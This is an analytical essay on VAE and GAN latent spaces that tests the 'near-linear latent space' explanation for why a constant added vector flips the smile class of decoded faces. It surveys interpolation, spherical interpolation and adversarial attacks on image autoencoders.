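# Near-linear latent spaces, image interpolation and why adding a vector to an encoding changes its class

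## Latent spaces and the explanation to be tested

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make the restored image as close as possible to the original. The list is much shorter than the image, so the networks cannot simply pass the pixels through. *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2025) describes this arrangement as an information bottleneck. The list is called the image's latent code, and the vector space containing all such codes is called the latent space. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also produce images from latent codes, but they have no encoder.

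Codes are vectors, so they can be added together, and the results are often intelligible. For instance, adding one fixed vector to the codes of many unsmiling faces can make them decode to smiling faces. It is not obvious why this works, since a decoder is a heavily nonlinear function and its training need not involve any labels for smiles. *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) attributes it to the near-linear structure of the latent space, citing as evidence that straight lines between codes decode to smooth transitions between images. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that can be true or false independently.

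### Autoencoders, VAEs and GANs

The compression can be severe. Creswell and colleagues used colour photographs of faces, each with 64 by 64 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers per picture. Their encoder reduced these to 200, about one for every sixty. The generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) makes 1024 by 1024 pixel images of faces, each with over three million values, from 512 latent numbers and random noise that determines details such as the placement of single hairs.

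Training a plain autoencoder does not constrain how it decodes points between the codes of training images. *Generative Models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a very powerful encoder places every training image at its own point on a single axis and the decoder restores each one perfectly. A point halfway between two of those codes could still decode to anything.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder is vague on purpose. For each coordinate of the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. The training procedure draws a random code from this small Gaussian cloud, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and hands it to the decoder. The decoder therefore has to restore the image from a whole neighbourhood of codes. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

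loss = reconstruction error + α · KL

The reconstruction error compares the restored image with the original. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's cloud lies from a fixed distribution, the prior, which is the same for every image. When the prior is a standard Gaussian and the cloud is Gaussian too, the term has an exact formula, a sum over the coordinates j of the code:

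KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but if it has those values for every image, it carries no information about any of them. A coordinate that specifies the image precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds about 3.8, while a less precise one, with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, adds about 0.44. The KL term therefore pulls the code distributions of different images towards the origin and makes them overlap. The reconstruction error pushes them apart, since the decoder cannot restore two different images from the same code. The weight α sets the balance between these two effects. Kingma and Welling's objective corresponds to α = 1. Creswell and colleagues used 0.1, which, other things being equal, lets codes stray further from the prior.

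The prior is usually the standard Gaussian N(0, I), in which every coordinate is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It is chosen mostly for convenience, because it gives the closed formula above and is easy to sample from. If the codes of the whole dataset, taken together, roughly follow this prior, we can draw a random code from it and decode that code into a new image. For this reason, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists roughly following the prior as a requirement on the encoder.

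The choice also loses little generality. *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) explains that a sufficiently complicated function can turn d normal variables into any distribution in d dimensions. Its example is the function g(z) = z/10 + z/‖z‖, which turns a round Gaussian blob in the plane into a ring. A Gaussian prior therefore implies nothing about straight lines, because the decoder can still bend the space as much as the data require. In the ring example, a straight line from a code on the far right of the blob to one on the far left runs close to the centre, where the decoded point moves quickly around half the ring, or jumps across the hole if the line passes exactly through the centre.

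A GAN starts with a random code. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator, which turns these codes into images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. The generator does the same job as a VAE's decoder, but a GAN has no encoder, so a user who wants to edit a real photograph has to search for a code that reproduces it or train another network to supply one. The prior does not have to be Gaussian. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, drew 100 latent numbers from a uniform distribution for each 64-by-64 image.

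### Lines, boundaries and added vectors

Linear interpolation means decoding the points on the straight line between two codes, z_A and z_B:

z(t) = (1 − t) z_A + t z_B = z_A + t (z_B − z_A), with t running from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues already printed a row of handwritten digits made this way. The right-hand form of the equation shows why interpolation and vector addition look like the same subject. To interpolate from A to B, we start at z_A and add a growing share of the difference vector z_B − z_A. Every interpolation is therefore also an additive perturbation (a vector added to a code before decoding).

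We need a classifier to say whether adding a vector changes an image's class. Suppose a classifier takes a decoded face and returns a number between 0 and 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as a smile. The latent boundary is the set of codes at which the class changes. In a 200-dimensional latent space, it is ordinarily a 199-dimensional surface. It depends on both the decoder and the classifier, so replacing either one moves it. The surface need not be flat or even connected. If it is a hyperplane, the boundary is linear, and the class of a code z depends only on the sign of w·z + b, a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant.

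Creswell and colleagues considered several kinds of additive perturbation. The added vector could be tailored, depending on the image, its label and its code, or constant, the same for every code of a class. They chose a constant vector, adding it to go from one class to the other and subtracting it to go back. They had in mind an attacker who intercepts codes between a sender and a receiver, and who would rather compute one vector in advance than a new one for each message. Constant vectors are equally useful for legitimate image editing. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) fits a hyperplane between the codes of faces with and without some attribute, and uses the direction perpendicular to it as an edit.

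If the decoder can produce at least one image of the other class, with code z_B, then every code z has a tailored vector that changes its class. That vector is z_B − z, since adding it to z gives z_B, and it exists whatever the structure of the space. A constant vector has to change the class of nearly all codes of a class, and there is no general reason why such a vector should exist. Only the success of a constant vector therefore needs to be explained by the structure of the space.

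### The explanation as four premises

Creswell and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a single learned vector reliably changed the class of decoded faces. Early in the paper they credit this "primarily to the near-linear structure of the VAE latent space", but in the discussion they call the link only likely. Their reasoning there, step by step, is as follows.

1. Straight lines between latent codes decode to smooth transitions between images.
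2. So the latent space is near-linear.
3. If the two endpoints belong to different classes, the vector from one to the other crosses the latent boundary.
4. So the same vector, added to other codes of the starting class, takes them across as well.

They cite two works for the first premise, one more useful than the other. Radford and colleagues interpolated between random points and got smooth transitions between bedrooms. Kingma and Welling show a grid of images decoded from regularly chosen points in a two-dimensional latent space, which gives a good impression of gradual change but doesn't involve a line between the codes of two given images.

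Premise 3 is true in any latent space. The endpoints lie in different classes by assumption, so any path between them must cross the boundary, smoothly or not. The vector z_B − z_A is tailored to z_A. Premise 3 is therefore not supported by the first two premises and is not evidence for near-linearity.

The argument depends most on the remaining premise, premise 4, because the experiment used one vector for thousands of faces. This step is easy to miss in the original wording. The passage's conclusion is that interpolation between two images "would allow movement of samples from one class to the other" along the vector between them. The argument is about one pair of images until the plural "samples" extends it to all images.

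### Four meanings of "near-linear"

What makes the step look small is the phrase in premise 2, which can mean at least four things:

- The points on a straight line between two codes all decode to plausible images, which change gradually along the way.
- The space has flatness: straight latent lines decode to nearly the shortest paths available among the images that the decoder can produce.
- The space has shared directions, vectors whose addition changes the same attribute by about the same amount whatever the starting code.
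- Latent boundaries are linear, so that a hyperplane separates smiling from unsmiling codes.

Smooth interpolation is evidence that images along straight lines in the latent space are plausible, which is nearly the same claim. Premise 4 needs shared directions or linear boundaries, and the argument moves from one claim to the other by using "near-linear" for both. Later researchers measured some of these properties separately and found that they do not always improve together. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* uses different metrics for the smoothness of interpolation and the separability of classes, and one design change made the first slightly worse and the second much better. Flatness is also a separate property. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (Shao, Kumar and Fletcher, 2017) points out that a rolled-up sheet of paper is flat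 in the geometer's sense but still highly nonlinear.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an influential work on editing faces with GANs, makes a similar argument to that of Creswell and colleagues. It starts from the same observation, that images change continuously under linear interpolation. Shen and colleagues note that the line between two codes defines a direction and that a direction defines a hyperplane, and they "therefore" assume a separating hyperplane for every yes-or-no attribute. Every direction does have hyperplanes perpendicular to it, but it doesn't follow that any of them separates smiling faces from the rest. Shen and colleagues do at least call this step an assumption, and they test it.

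Researchers still make this inference. *Adapters as Data* (2026) trains an autoencoder on adapters, small sets of weights that each teach an image generator one person's face. It then adds and interpolates codes to test whether the autoencoder's latent space is "organized". The interpolations were smooth, but so were interpolations between the raw weights, without the autoencoder. This suggests that smoothness is weak evidence of what the latent space contributes.

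Neural network researchers have recently had a similar confusion over the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal vector spaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims", and that a single analysis can switch between them without notice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such claims become well defined only once one has examined the model, the location within it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The equivalent for latent codes would be to name the decoder, the classifier, the attribute and the set of codes to which the vector is added.

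"Near-linear" could also literally mean that the decoder itself is close to a linear map, a fixed matrix times the code plus a constant, but this is very unlikely to be the meaning intended in the argument. With an exactly linear decoder, the code halfway between two others would decode to the pixel-by-pixel average of their images. For two faces in different poses, that average shows both faces superimposed, whereas the interpolations that first impressed people show a third face. How close a decoder is to linear can also be measured. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that linear approximations account for about 65% of the response of the image VAEs it examines.

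Premise 4 can fail even when everything before it holds. Suppose the latent space has two coordinates and the decoder draws a mouth whose upward curve equals their product, z₁z₂, so that faces smile when the coordinates have the same sign. Images change gradually along every straight line. The code (1, 1) gives a smile and (−1, 1) a frown, so the difference vector from smile to frown is (−2, 0). Adding it to (0.5, 1.5) gives (−1.5, 1.5), which is a frown, but adding it to (−1, −1) gives (−3, −1), which is a broader smile. Under a Gaussian prior, half of all codes for smiles have two negative coordinates, and this vector turns none of them into frowns. If the boundary were linear, adding a vector v would change the weighted sum w·z + b by w·v from any starting code, and a long enough v in the right direction would move nearly all the codes for smiles across the boundary.

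## The smile experiment: one vector added to every encoding

The vector in the last example failed on half the codes for smiles. Creswell and colleagues report finding a constant vector for real photographs that works on almost any code. They used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labeled 1 for smiling or 0 for not smiling, and set 100 aside for testing. They did not crop the photographs, so the 200 numbers in each code had to represent hair and background as well as the mouth.

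### Learning the vector

To learn the vector Δz, Creswell and colleagues had a smile classifier score the picture decoded from z + Δz, where z is the code of a face. Training adjusts Δz over many faces to reduce

loss = BCE(1 − y, ỹ) + ‖Δz‖ₚ

where y is the face's label, ỹ is the classifier's score, and BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong scores. For an unsmiling face the target 1 − y is 1, and the first term is simply −log ỹ. It equals 0.69 at a score of 0.5, where the class changes, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.98. The loss thus keeps falling well beyond the boundary, and training favours a vector that carries faces deep into the other class over one that barely gets them across.

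The second term penalises long vectors, and Creswell and colleagues tried two versions of it. The L2 norm (p = 2) is the vector's ordinary length. The L1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, which is larger when the same length is spread over many coordinates. For example, (3, 0) and (2.1, 2.1) have almost the same L2 norm, but their L1 norms are 3 and 4.2. Creswell and colleagues reasoned that a receiver would be less likely to notice a change in only a few coordinates. The L1 penalty produced sparser vectors but had no clear effect on the attack's overall quality.

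They ran both versions in three settings:

- Independent: they trained the VAE without labels and learned the vector afterwards.
- Poisoning: they learned the vector while the VAE was still training.
- Poisoning+Class: they did the same, but also penalised the VAE for reconstructions that the classifier got wrong.

The independent setting best tests the structure a VAE learns by itself. In the Poisoning+Class setting, training rewards the VAE for keeping smiling and unsmiling faces distinct, so adding a vector may work there because of the labels.

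### The scores and their limits

A classifier that had no part in learning the vector evaluated the results. The table gives its average confidence in the class that each group of pictures should show. "Reconstructed" pictures come from unaltered codes.

| Setting | Penalty | Smile, reconstructed | No smile → smile | No smile, reconstructed | Smile → no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L2 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
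| Poisoning | L2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Poisoning+Class | L2 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Independent | L1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Poisoning | L1 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Poisoning+Class | L1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Creswell and colleagues had expected the independent attack to be harder, but it worked about as well as the others. This suggests that learning to reconstruct faces is enough to arrange the codes in whatever way makes the vector work.

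The artificial smiles scored much higher than photographs of real ones, which averaged 0.80, probably because the vector was trained to maximise a classifier's score. Using a second classifier for the evaluation only partly guards against a vector that exploits the quirks of the first, since classifiers trained for the same task often share weaknesses. The decoded pictures are better evidence. Creswell and colleagues printed randomly chosen examples and describe the change as obvious in most cases.

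They also wanted the tampering to be hard to detect, so they compared the scores of altered faces with those of untouched faces of the same class. The gap ranged from 0.00 to 0.20, so a receiver who tracked the classifier's confidence might notice some of these attacks. The abstract, however, describes the probabilities before and after as "approximately equal".

An average confidence gives only a lower bound on the flip rate. A face that stays on the wrong side of the boundary scores below 0.5, and no face scores above 1, so if a share f of the faces fail, the average can be at most 1 − f/2. An average of 0.98 allows at most 4% failures, and 0.95 at most 10%. By the same arithmetic, the average of 0.85 for reconstructed unsmiling faces allows up to 30% of them to count as smiling before the vector is added. In the worst case, the vector in the independent setting with the L2 penalty changed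 the class of only 66% of the unsmiling faces (96% minus 30%) and 48% of the smiling ones. The true figures are probably much higher, but confirming that would require counting the flips.

The test set was small, too. If the 100 faces were divided about equally between the classes, each face accounted for two percentage points of its class's result. Creswell and colleagues tested only one attribute, and they acknowledge that some of the faces labelled as smiling were not clearly smiling. They also did not try a random vector of the same length. It would probably have changed few classes, since a random vector in 200 dimensions typically has only about 7% of its length (1/√200) along any given direction. That result would have shown that the direction of the shift matters and not just its size.

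The biggest gap is in the explanation, because Creswell and colleagues did not measure linearity. They could have fitted a hyperplane to the codes, or checked whether the vector changed the scores of different faces by similar amounts. They could also have compared VAEs whose latent spaces differed in linearity, to see whether the vector worked better in the more linear ones. Without any such measurement, near-linearity could explain why the vector worked, but so could other things, such as a curved boundary and a vector long enough to cross it.

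### Multiplying instead of adding

Creswell and colleagues connect only one comparison with linearity, the one between adding and multiplying. In the multiplicative version, the new code is z · (1 + Δz), computed coordinate by coordinate. A coordinate stays the same where Δz is 0 and changes sign where Δz is −2. This can switch the class only if some coordinates have opposite signs for smiling and unsmiling faces, which VAE training does not guarantee. In preliminary experiments, multiplication worked less well than addition, and faces classified as smiling often ended up smiling more intensely. Creswell and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had already treated those faces as unsmiling. They write that the weaker results "might be a reflection of the near-linear structure" of the latent space.

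When the decoder sets the mouth's curve by z₁z₂, multiplying every code by (−1, 1) swaps all smiles and frowns, but no single vector turns every frown into a smile when added and every smile into a frown when subtracted. Creswell and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, which is evidence against that kind of nonlinear structure.

The failure of multiplication is weak evidence for linear structure, however. Multiplying each coordinate by a fixed number is also a linear operation, and it can work in a space with a linear boundary. If the sign of a single coordinate decided whether a face smiled, the boundary would be a hyperplane, and reversing that sign would switch every face. Multiplication is more likely to fail when the smile depends on a weighted sum of many coordinates, because it then has to reverse most of them, along with everything else they encode. Its failure may therefore depend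 more on how the smile is spread over the coordinates than on whether the boundary is flat. Creswell and colleagues also give no scores for the multiplicative version, so it is unclear how much worse it was.

### What counts as success

Let z be the code of a face of class y. A vector v succeeds on this face if the classifier assigns the picture decoded from z to class y and the picture decoded from z + v to the other class, and a human viewer would agree with both labels. The success rate of a constant vector is the share of a class's faces on which it succeeds.

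The definition includes a human viewer to exclude adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person still sees the old class while a classifier assigns a new one. If Δz had only produced such images, we would have learned about a weakness in the classifier but little about how smiles are arranged in the latent space. Creswell and colleagues call their method an adversarial attack, but they want the image itself to change, so that the receiver sees a smile where the sender saw none.

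Earlier attacks on autoencoders had a similar aim but altered the input image instead of the code. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) looked for a small distortion that would give an image nearly the same code as a target image. This proved much harder than fooling a classifier. Across 25 pairs of images from each of two digit datasets, the output approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) extended the tests to CelebA and found that DRAW, a VAE with recurrence and an attention mechanism, resisted the attacks better than simpler VAEs.

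*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) described the sender and receiver scenario that Creswell and colleagues adopted. In its example, the sender picks what looks like a photograph of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns the image's code into a request for money. Kos and colleagues' best method also altered an image to bring its code close to that of a target image. On photographs of house numbers, about 85 of 100 altered images decoded to convincing zeros, compared with about 5 when they matched the decoded pictures instead of the codes. They counted successes image by image. On handwritten digits, they checked that random noise of the same magnitude had no significant effect on the output.

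Kos and colleagues also showed why a classifier's output is not enough to judge the result. In another version of the attack, they trained a classifier on the codes, then altered images of handwritten digits until the classifier labeled them as zeros. This worked every time, but many of the decoded pictures were still not zeros.

When these attacks on the input work, the decoded picture changes class, as in the smile experiment. But the attacks don't need linear structure in the latent space, because the attacker computes a separate distortion for every image.

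Some researchers add vectors to codes to fool a classifier without changing the image's true class. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) searched for a separate vector for each code, changing no coordinate by more than 0.3, that would make a classifier mislabel the decoded image. They counted an image only if its original class was still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. To ensure this, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so that a decoder trained on fives would produce only fives. Creswell and colleagues, by contrast, count a change in the true class as a success.

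Researchers still use latent codes in both ways. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises a code for each image, in the VAE of the image generator Stable Diffusion, to fool classifiers. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) moves an image's code partway towards the code of an image from another class to look for faults in a classifier. A step towards the other code can fool the classifier or change the image's actual class, depending on the step's length and where the classifier's boundary lies.

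In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make this last point by distinguishing a learned boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, from the true boundary, where the correct answer changes. A search that stops as soon as it crosses the learned boundary may produce a "6" without the features of a real 6. They tested this on photographs of galaxies. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. When they added altered images from near its boundary to the training data, labelled with their target classes, accuracy fell to 79.7%. When they instead added images pushed further into the target class, accuracy rose to 82.4%.

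The smile vector is less prone to this problem than a search for the nearest point across the boundary, because its training loss also rewards moving further past the boundary. But a classifier's high confidence does not prove that a picture has crossed the true boundary.

### Later tests

Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, used the same explanation for a different result. They estimated the mean and spread of each class's codes, then mixed a vector based on the second most likely class into an image's code. They preferred addition to multiplication because linear interpolations in latent space look smooth and realistic, and they wrote of exploiting the space's "additive property". They counted an attack as successful when the classifier and a human viewer disagreed about the image. The smile vector would fail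 this test when it works as intended, because the classifier and the viewer agree that the face now smiles. Since the additive property is used to explain both real changes of class and changes only in the classifier's label, it cannot by itself explain either.

The attack fooled classifiers on about 50% of handwritten digits, 80% of house numbers and 46% of CelebA faces, which the classifier had to sort by gender. A standard attack on the pixels fooled them on 10.4%, 20.5% and 59.9%, though Upadhyay and Mukherjee caution that the two kinds of attack are not comparable. The rates are based on the classifier's accuracy, so they may include images that had really changed class. It is also doubtful how much addition contributed to the results. The new code was α times the original code plus β times the class vector, and the best result for handwritten digits came with α = 0 and β = 1. Taken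 literally, these values remove the original code from the sum, although it still influenced the noise in the class vector.

Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, tested how badly a small shift in a latent code can damage the decoded image. They present their work as the first of its kind, although Creswell and colleagues had tampered with latent codes six years earlier. For each code, they searched within a fixed distance for the shift that changed the decoded image the most, or that brought it closest to an all-black picture. In a 10-dimensional VAE for handwritten digits, where codes drawn from the prior typically have a length of about 3, a shift of length 1 turned the output almost completely black. The outputs also deteriorated badly for clothing and CelebA faces.

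An attack here succeeds if it distorts the output, whether or not the result belongs to any class. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) says that untargeted attacks on autoencoders typically aim for maximum distortion within a fixed limit on the perturbation. Lu and Chen's results do not contradict the smile experiment, because they tailored every shift to its code and looked for the worst one. But the results show that the decoder can be very sensitive to shifts in some directions, even if the lines between the codes of real images decode to smooth transitions.

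Deterministic autoencoders, which output a single code instead of a distribution, were slightly more robust than VAEs to shifts in the code, though the gap nearly vanished on CelebA. Tabacof and colleagues found VAEs slightly more resistant to attacks on the input, so robustness to one kind of attack may not carry over to the other. Lu and Chen also found that VAEs trained more strongly to encode separate features in separate coordinates were less robust to shifts in the code.

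Training can reduce this sensitivity. Lu and Chen trained a VAE's decoder on codes with harmful shifts, which helped against attacks of similar size but not against much larger ones. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reported that adversarial training improved both the robustness and the image quality of VAEs.

In a newer experiment, Cao and colleagues edited 1,024 faces generated by the GAN StyleGAN3 to switch them between "smiling face" and "face". They classified the results with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. After 5 small steps in latent space, 70.6% of the faces were in the target class, after 10 steps 95.7%, and after 20 steps 99.3%. These are actual rates of class change, measured on a test set ten times as large as that of Creswell and colleagues. However, CLIP also supplied the labels for training the method, so no independent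 classifier checked the results.

The method uses a neural network to compute each step from the current code, its present class and the target class, rather than adding a constant vector, so different faces can take different, even curved, routes. Near-perfect flip rates are therefore possible without a single vector that works for every face. Searching for a separate vector for each code can also fail. In the same work, an ordinary gradient search in a VAE for handwritten digits reached the target class only 83% of the time. Cao and colleagues attribute the failures to vanishing gradients, which can stop the search before it reaches that class.

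## Interpolation: what a smooth transition between two images shows

Creswell and colleagues took their evidence for near-linearity from earlier work with other models, which had shown smooth transitions along straight lines between codes. That work addressed different questions, and a smooth transition is compatible with almost any arrangement of the classes.

### The early demonstrations

In an early study of interpolation inside neural networks, *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012), Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues judged the results by how plausible they looked. They suspected that deeper layers unfold the data, so that a straight line between two examples stays among realistic images. They trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs of faces, then interpolated between the pixels of two images, between their first-layer codes, and between their second-layer codes.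 Halfway between a face and its 200th-nearest neighbour in the dataset, the pixel average had two overlapping mouths, while interpolating in the second layer gave a face with one mouth. Between nearest neighbours, depth made no visible difference.

Interpolations between examples of different classes passed through implausible patterns in the pixels and the first layer. The change was most abrupt in the second layer, which Bengio and colleagues preferred, where the image "almost jumps" from one class to the other. Averaging pixels gave the least plausible images, even though it is exactly linear and about as smooth as a transition can be, since every pixel changes at a constant rate.

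The grids of Kingma and Welling came from two-dimensional latent spaces, one for digits and one for faces. Each row or column follows a straight line parallel to an axis, but the steps along it are uneven. Kingma and Welling spaced the points so that the prior gives each interval the same probability, which makes a step from the 5th to the 10th percentile about three times as long as one from the 50th to the 55th. Interpolation is also easier in two dimensions, because the codes of the training images can fill a plane much more densely than a 200-dimensional space. The decoder has therefore been trained near almost every point on the grid.

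Radford and colleagues used interpolation to check whether their GAN had memorised its training images, reasoning that sharp transitions would be a sign of memorisation. They interpolated between nine random points and reported that every interpolated image looked plausibly like a bedroom. In one row, a room without a window gradually gains a giant one, and in another, what looks like a television turns into a window.

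This is good evidence against memorisation, but weaker evidence about changing an image's class. All the images were of bedrooms, so the transitions crossed only boundaries between details, such as whether the room had a window. The endpoints were also random codes, not encodings of photographs.

### What smoothness can show

A standard decoder is a chain of continuous functions, so a continuous path of codes decodes to a continuous path of images. This is true even before training, when the images are meaningless, and for curved paths as well as straight ones. Continuity alone is therefore not evidence that a latent space is linear.

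When people call an interpolation smooth, they usually mean that neighbouring pictures in a printed row look alike. That depends on how fast the decoder's output changes and on the number of pictures. If the decoder has Lipschitz constant L, moving a code by a distance s changes the image by at most L·s. Two random codes in 200 dimensions typically lie about 20 apart, so a row of 11 images takes steps of length 2, and neighbouring images differ by at most 2L. With 1,001 images, the limit falls to 0.02L. Any decoder with a finite L looks smooth if the steps are small enough. A smooth row of ten pictures shows that the image changes at a moderate rate along that line, but not that the same direction would have the same effect on another image.

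Plausible intermediate images are stronger evidence than smoothness alone, since an untrained decoder would not produce them. They show that the decoder can turn codes between the two endpoints into realistic images, but it can do this even in regions where no codes were sampled during training.

In *ClusterGAN*, Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on handwritten digits without labels. Each input to the generator combined Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation (0.1) and a list with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. Each position of the 1 came to stand for a particular digit, and a separate classifier confirmed the match for 97% of generated images. When Mukherjee and colleagues moved gradually from one position to another, passing through lists with two entries of 0.5, the digits changed smoothly. They found this surprising because the lists never contained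 fractions during training, so the discriminator had never judged images generated from them.

Adding a constant vector should change a digit's class in this latent space almost by design. Subtracting 1 at the position for threes and adding 1 at the position for fives turns the code for a 3 into an ordinary code for a 5, with the noise unchanged. This would work just as well if all the codes in between decoded to nonsense.

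### From one pair of images to many

In any latent space, adding z_B − z_A to z_A gives z_B, so each interpolation has its own difference vector. These vectors need not resemble each other, even if every transition is smooth.

The difference between two images' codes can be very different from the vector that changes their class, even when one constant vector works well for the whole class. Suppose the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces form two standard Gaussian clouds in 200 dimensions, with centres 2 apart. The difference between one smiling code and one unsmiling code then has a length of about 20, while the shared shift between the classes has a length of only 2. The rest reflects other differences between the photographs, such as hair, pose and background. Adding this vector to a third face would probably change much more than the smile. It would also raise the typical length of the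 code from about 14 to about 24, far from any code the decoder was trained on.

Averaging over many faces removes most of this unwanted variation. Radford and colleagues needed to average three examples per concept before their arithmetic with codes became stable. Creswell and colleagues also learned their vector from many faces, so it is quite unlike the difference between the codes of two images. Its success depends on what many pairs have in common, which an interpolation between two images cannot show.

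Interpolation also requires good images all the way along, whereas an added vector only has to lead to a good endpoint. The receiver in the smile experiment decodes only z + Δz, so the attack would work equally well if the image at z + ½Δz were a blur or belonged to a third class. Smooth interpolation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a constant vector to work.

Gradual change may still make such a vector easier to find. Gradient descent adjusts the vector according to how small changes to it affect the classifier's score. If the score were flat almost everywhere and jumped at the boundary, most small changes would have no effect and so couldn't guide the training. This could help explain why the search succeeds, but not why one vector works for so many faces.

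### Straight lines and the length of codes

In high dimensions, a straight line between two random codes passes through a part of the latent space that the prior almost never samples. The squared length of a code drawn from the standard Gaussian is a sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so the length is close to √d. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7 in any high dimension. In 200 dimensions, the typical length is 14.1, and nearly all codes have lengths between 12 and 16. They form a thin shell around the origin, which is the typical region of the latent space.

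At the midpoint of two independent codes, each coordinate is the average of two independent values, which halves its variance. The length of the midpoint is therefore about √(200/2) = 10, almost six standard deviations below the typical length. Fewer than one in a billion codes drawn from the prior are that short. More generally, the length at a fraction t of the way along the line is about

√d · √((1 − t)² + t²)

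and it has already fallen to 12.8 after the first tenth.

A Gaussian's probability density is highest at the origin, so it is higher at the midpoint than at either end. But the region near the origin has so little volume that hardly any codes fall there. The decoder is therefore trained on almost no codes as short as the midpoint.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, described this problem using a 100-dimensional example, in which the length falls from about 10 to 7. White proposed spherical interpolation, which follows the shell instead of cutting through it. The formula comes from computer animation, where it produces smooth rotations:

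slerp(z_A, z_B, t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) · z_A + sin(tθ) · z_B] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two codes, which is close to 90° for independent codes in a high-dimensional space. At the midpoint, each code therefore has a weight of about 0.71 (sin 45°) instead of 0.5. The spherical midpoint lies in the same direction from the origin as the linear one but is about 1.41 times as far away, which brings the distance back to 14.1.

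White compared the two methods on DCGAN, the GAN design of Radford and colleagues, using the same endpoints for both. The linear rows had weak images in the middle, and the spherical rows did not. This model's prior was uniform rather than Gaussian, but for any prior whose coordinates are independent and centred on zero, the vector at the midpoint of a straight line is about 30% shorter than the endpoints. Creswell and colleagues cite DCGAN's interpolations as evidence of near-linearity. If a curve gives better transitions than a straight line in the same kind of model, good transitions are poor evidence that the space is linear. White did not assume linearity either, and mentioned work on a special prior "such that interpolations could be linear".

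The calculation doesn't carry over exactly to encoded photographs. The codes of two similar faces may be much less than 90° apart, in which case the midpoint shrinks less. If two codes have equal length and the angle between them is θ, their midpoint is cos(θ/2) times as long as either code, which is 13% shorter at 60°. The codes in the smile experiment may also have followed the prior less closely because of the low weight on the KL term.

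A code of the right length can still produce a poor image. White warned that latent spaces can contain dead zones, regions that the prior covers but the model did not learn to use. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) describes spherical interpolation as the standard method but reports that it performs poorly between codes recovered from natural images, as opposed to codes sampled at random.

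Adding a constant vector affects a code's length differently than interpolation does. If Δz has length 5 and is at right angles to a code of length 14.1, the new code has length √(200 + 25) = 15, which is still within the typical region. A moderate shift can end at an ordinary code even when the midpoint between two faces is not ordinary. The quality of midpoint images is therefore not evidence for or against the smile vector.

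A newer comparison suggests that the damage depends on the model as well as on the length. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They often work in the latent space of a VAE, whose decoder then produces the picture. In *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the VAE's codes with features from DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, and added a small encoder to capture fine detail. They interpolated between two random noise vectors with the class label fixed. Their model, SVG, produced smooth, high-quality images with both linear and spherical interpolation, while VAE-based models usually deteriorated with linear interpolation.

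The midpoint of a straight line between two of SVG's noise vectors is still about 30% shorter than the endpoints. Because these vectors have at least 98,304 coordinates, compared with 4,096 for a common VAE-based model, SVG's midpoints are much further from the typical region, measured in standard deviations. Shi and colleagues conclude that their feature space tolerates moderate deviations from the training distribution. However, their evidence consists of example pictures, and they interpolated the noise from which generation starts, not the encodings of images. Both endpoints also had the same class label, so the experiment provides little evidence about lines between classes.

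### Classes with nothing in between

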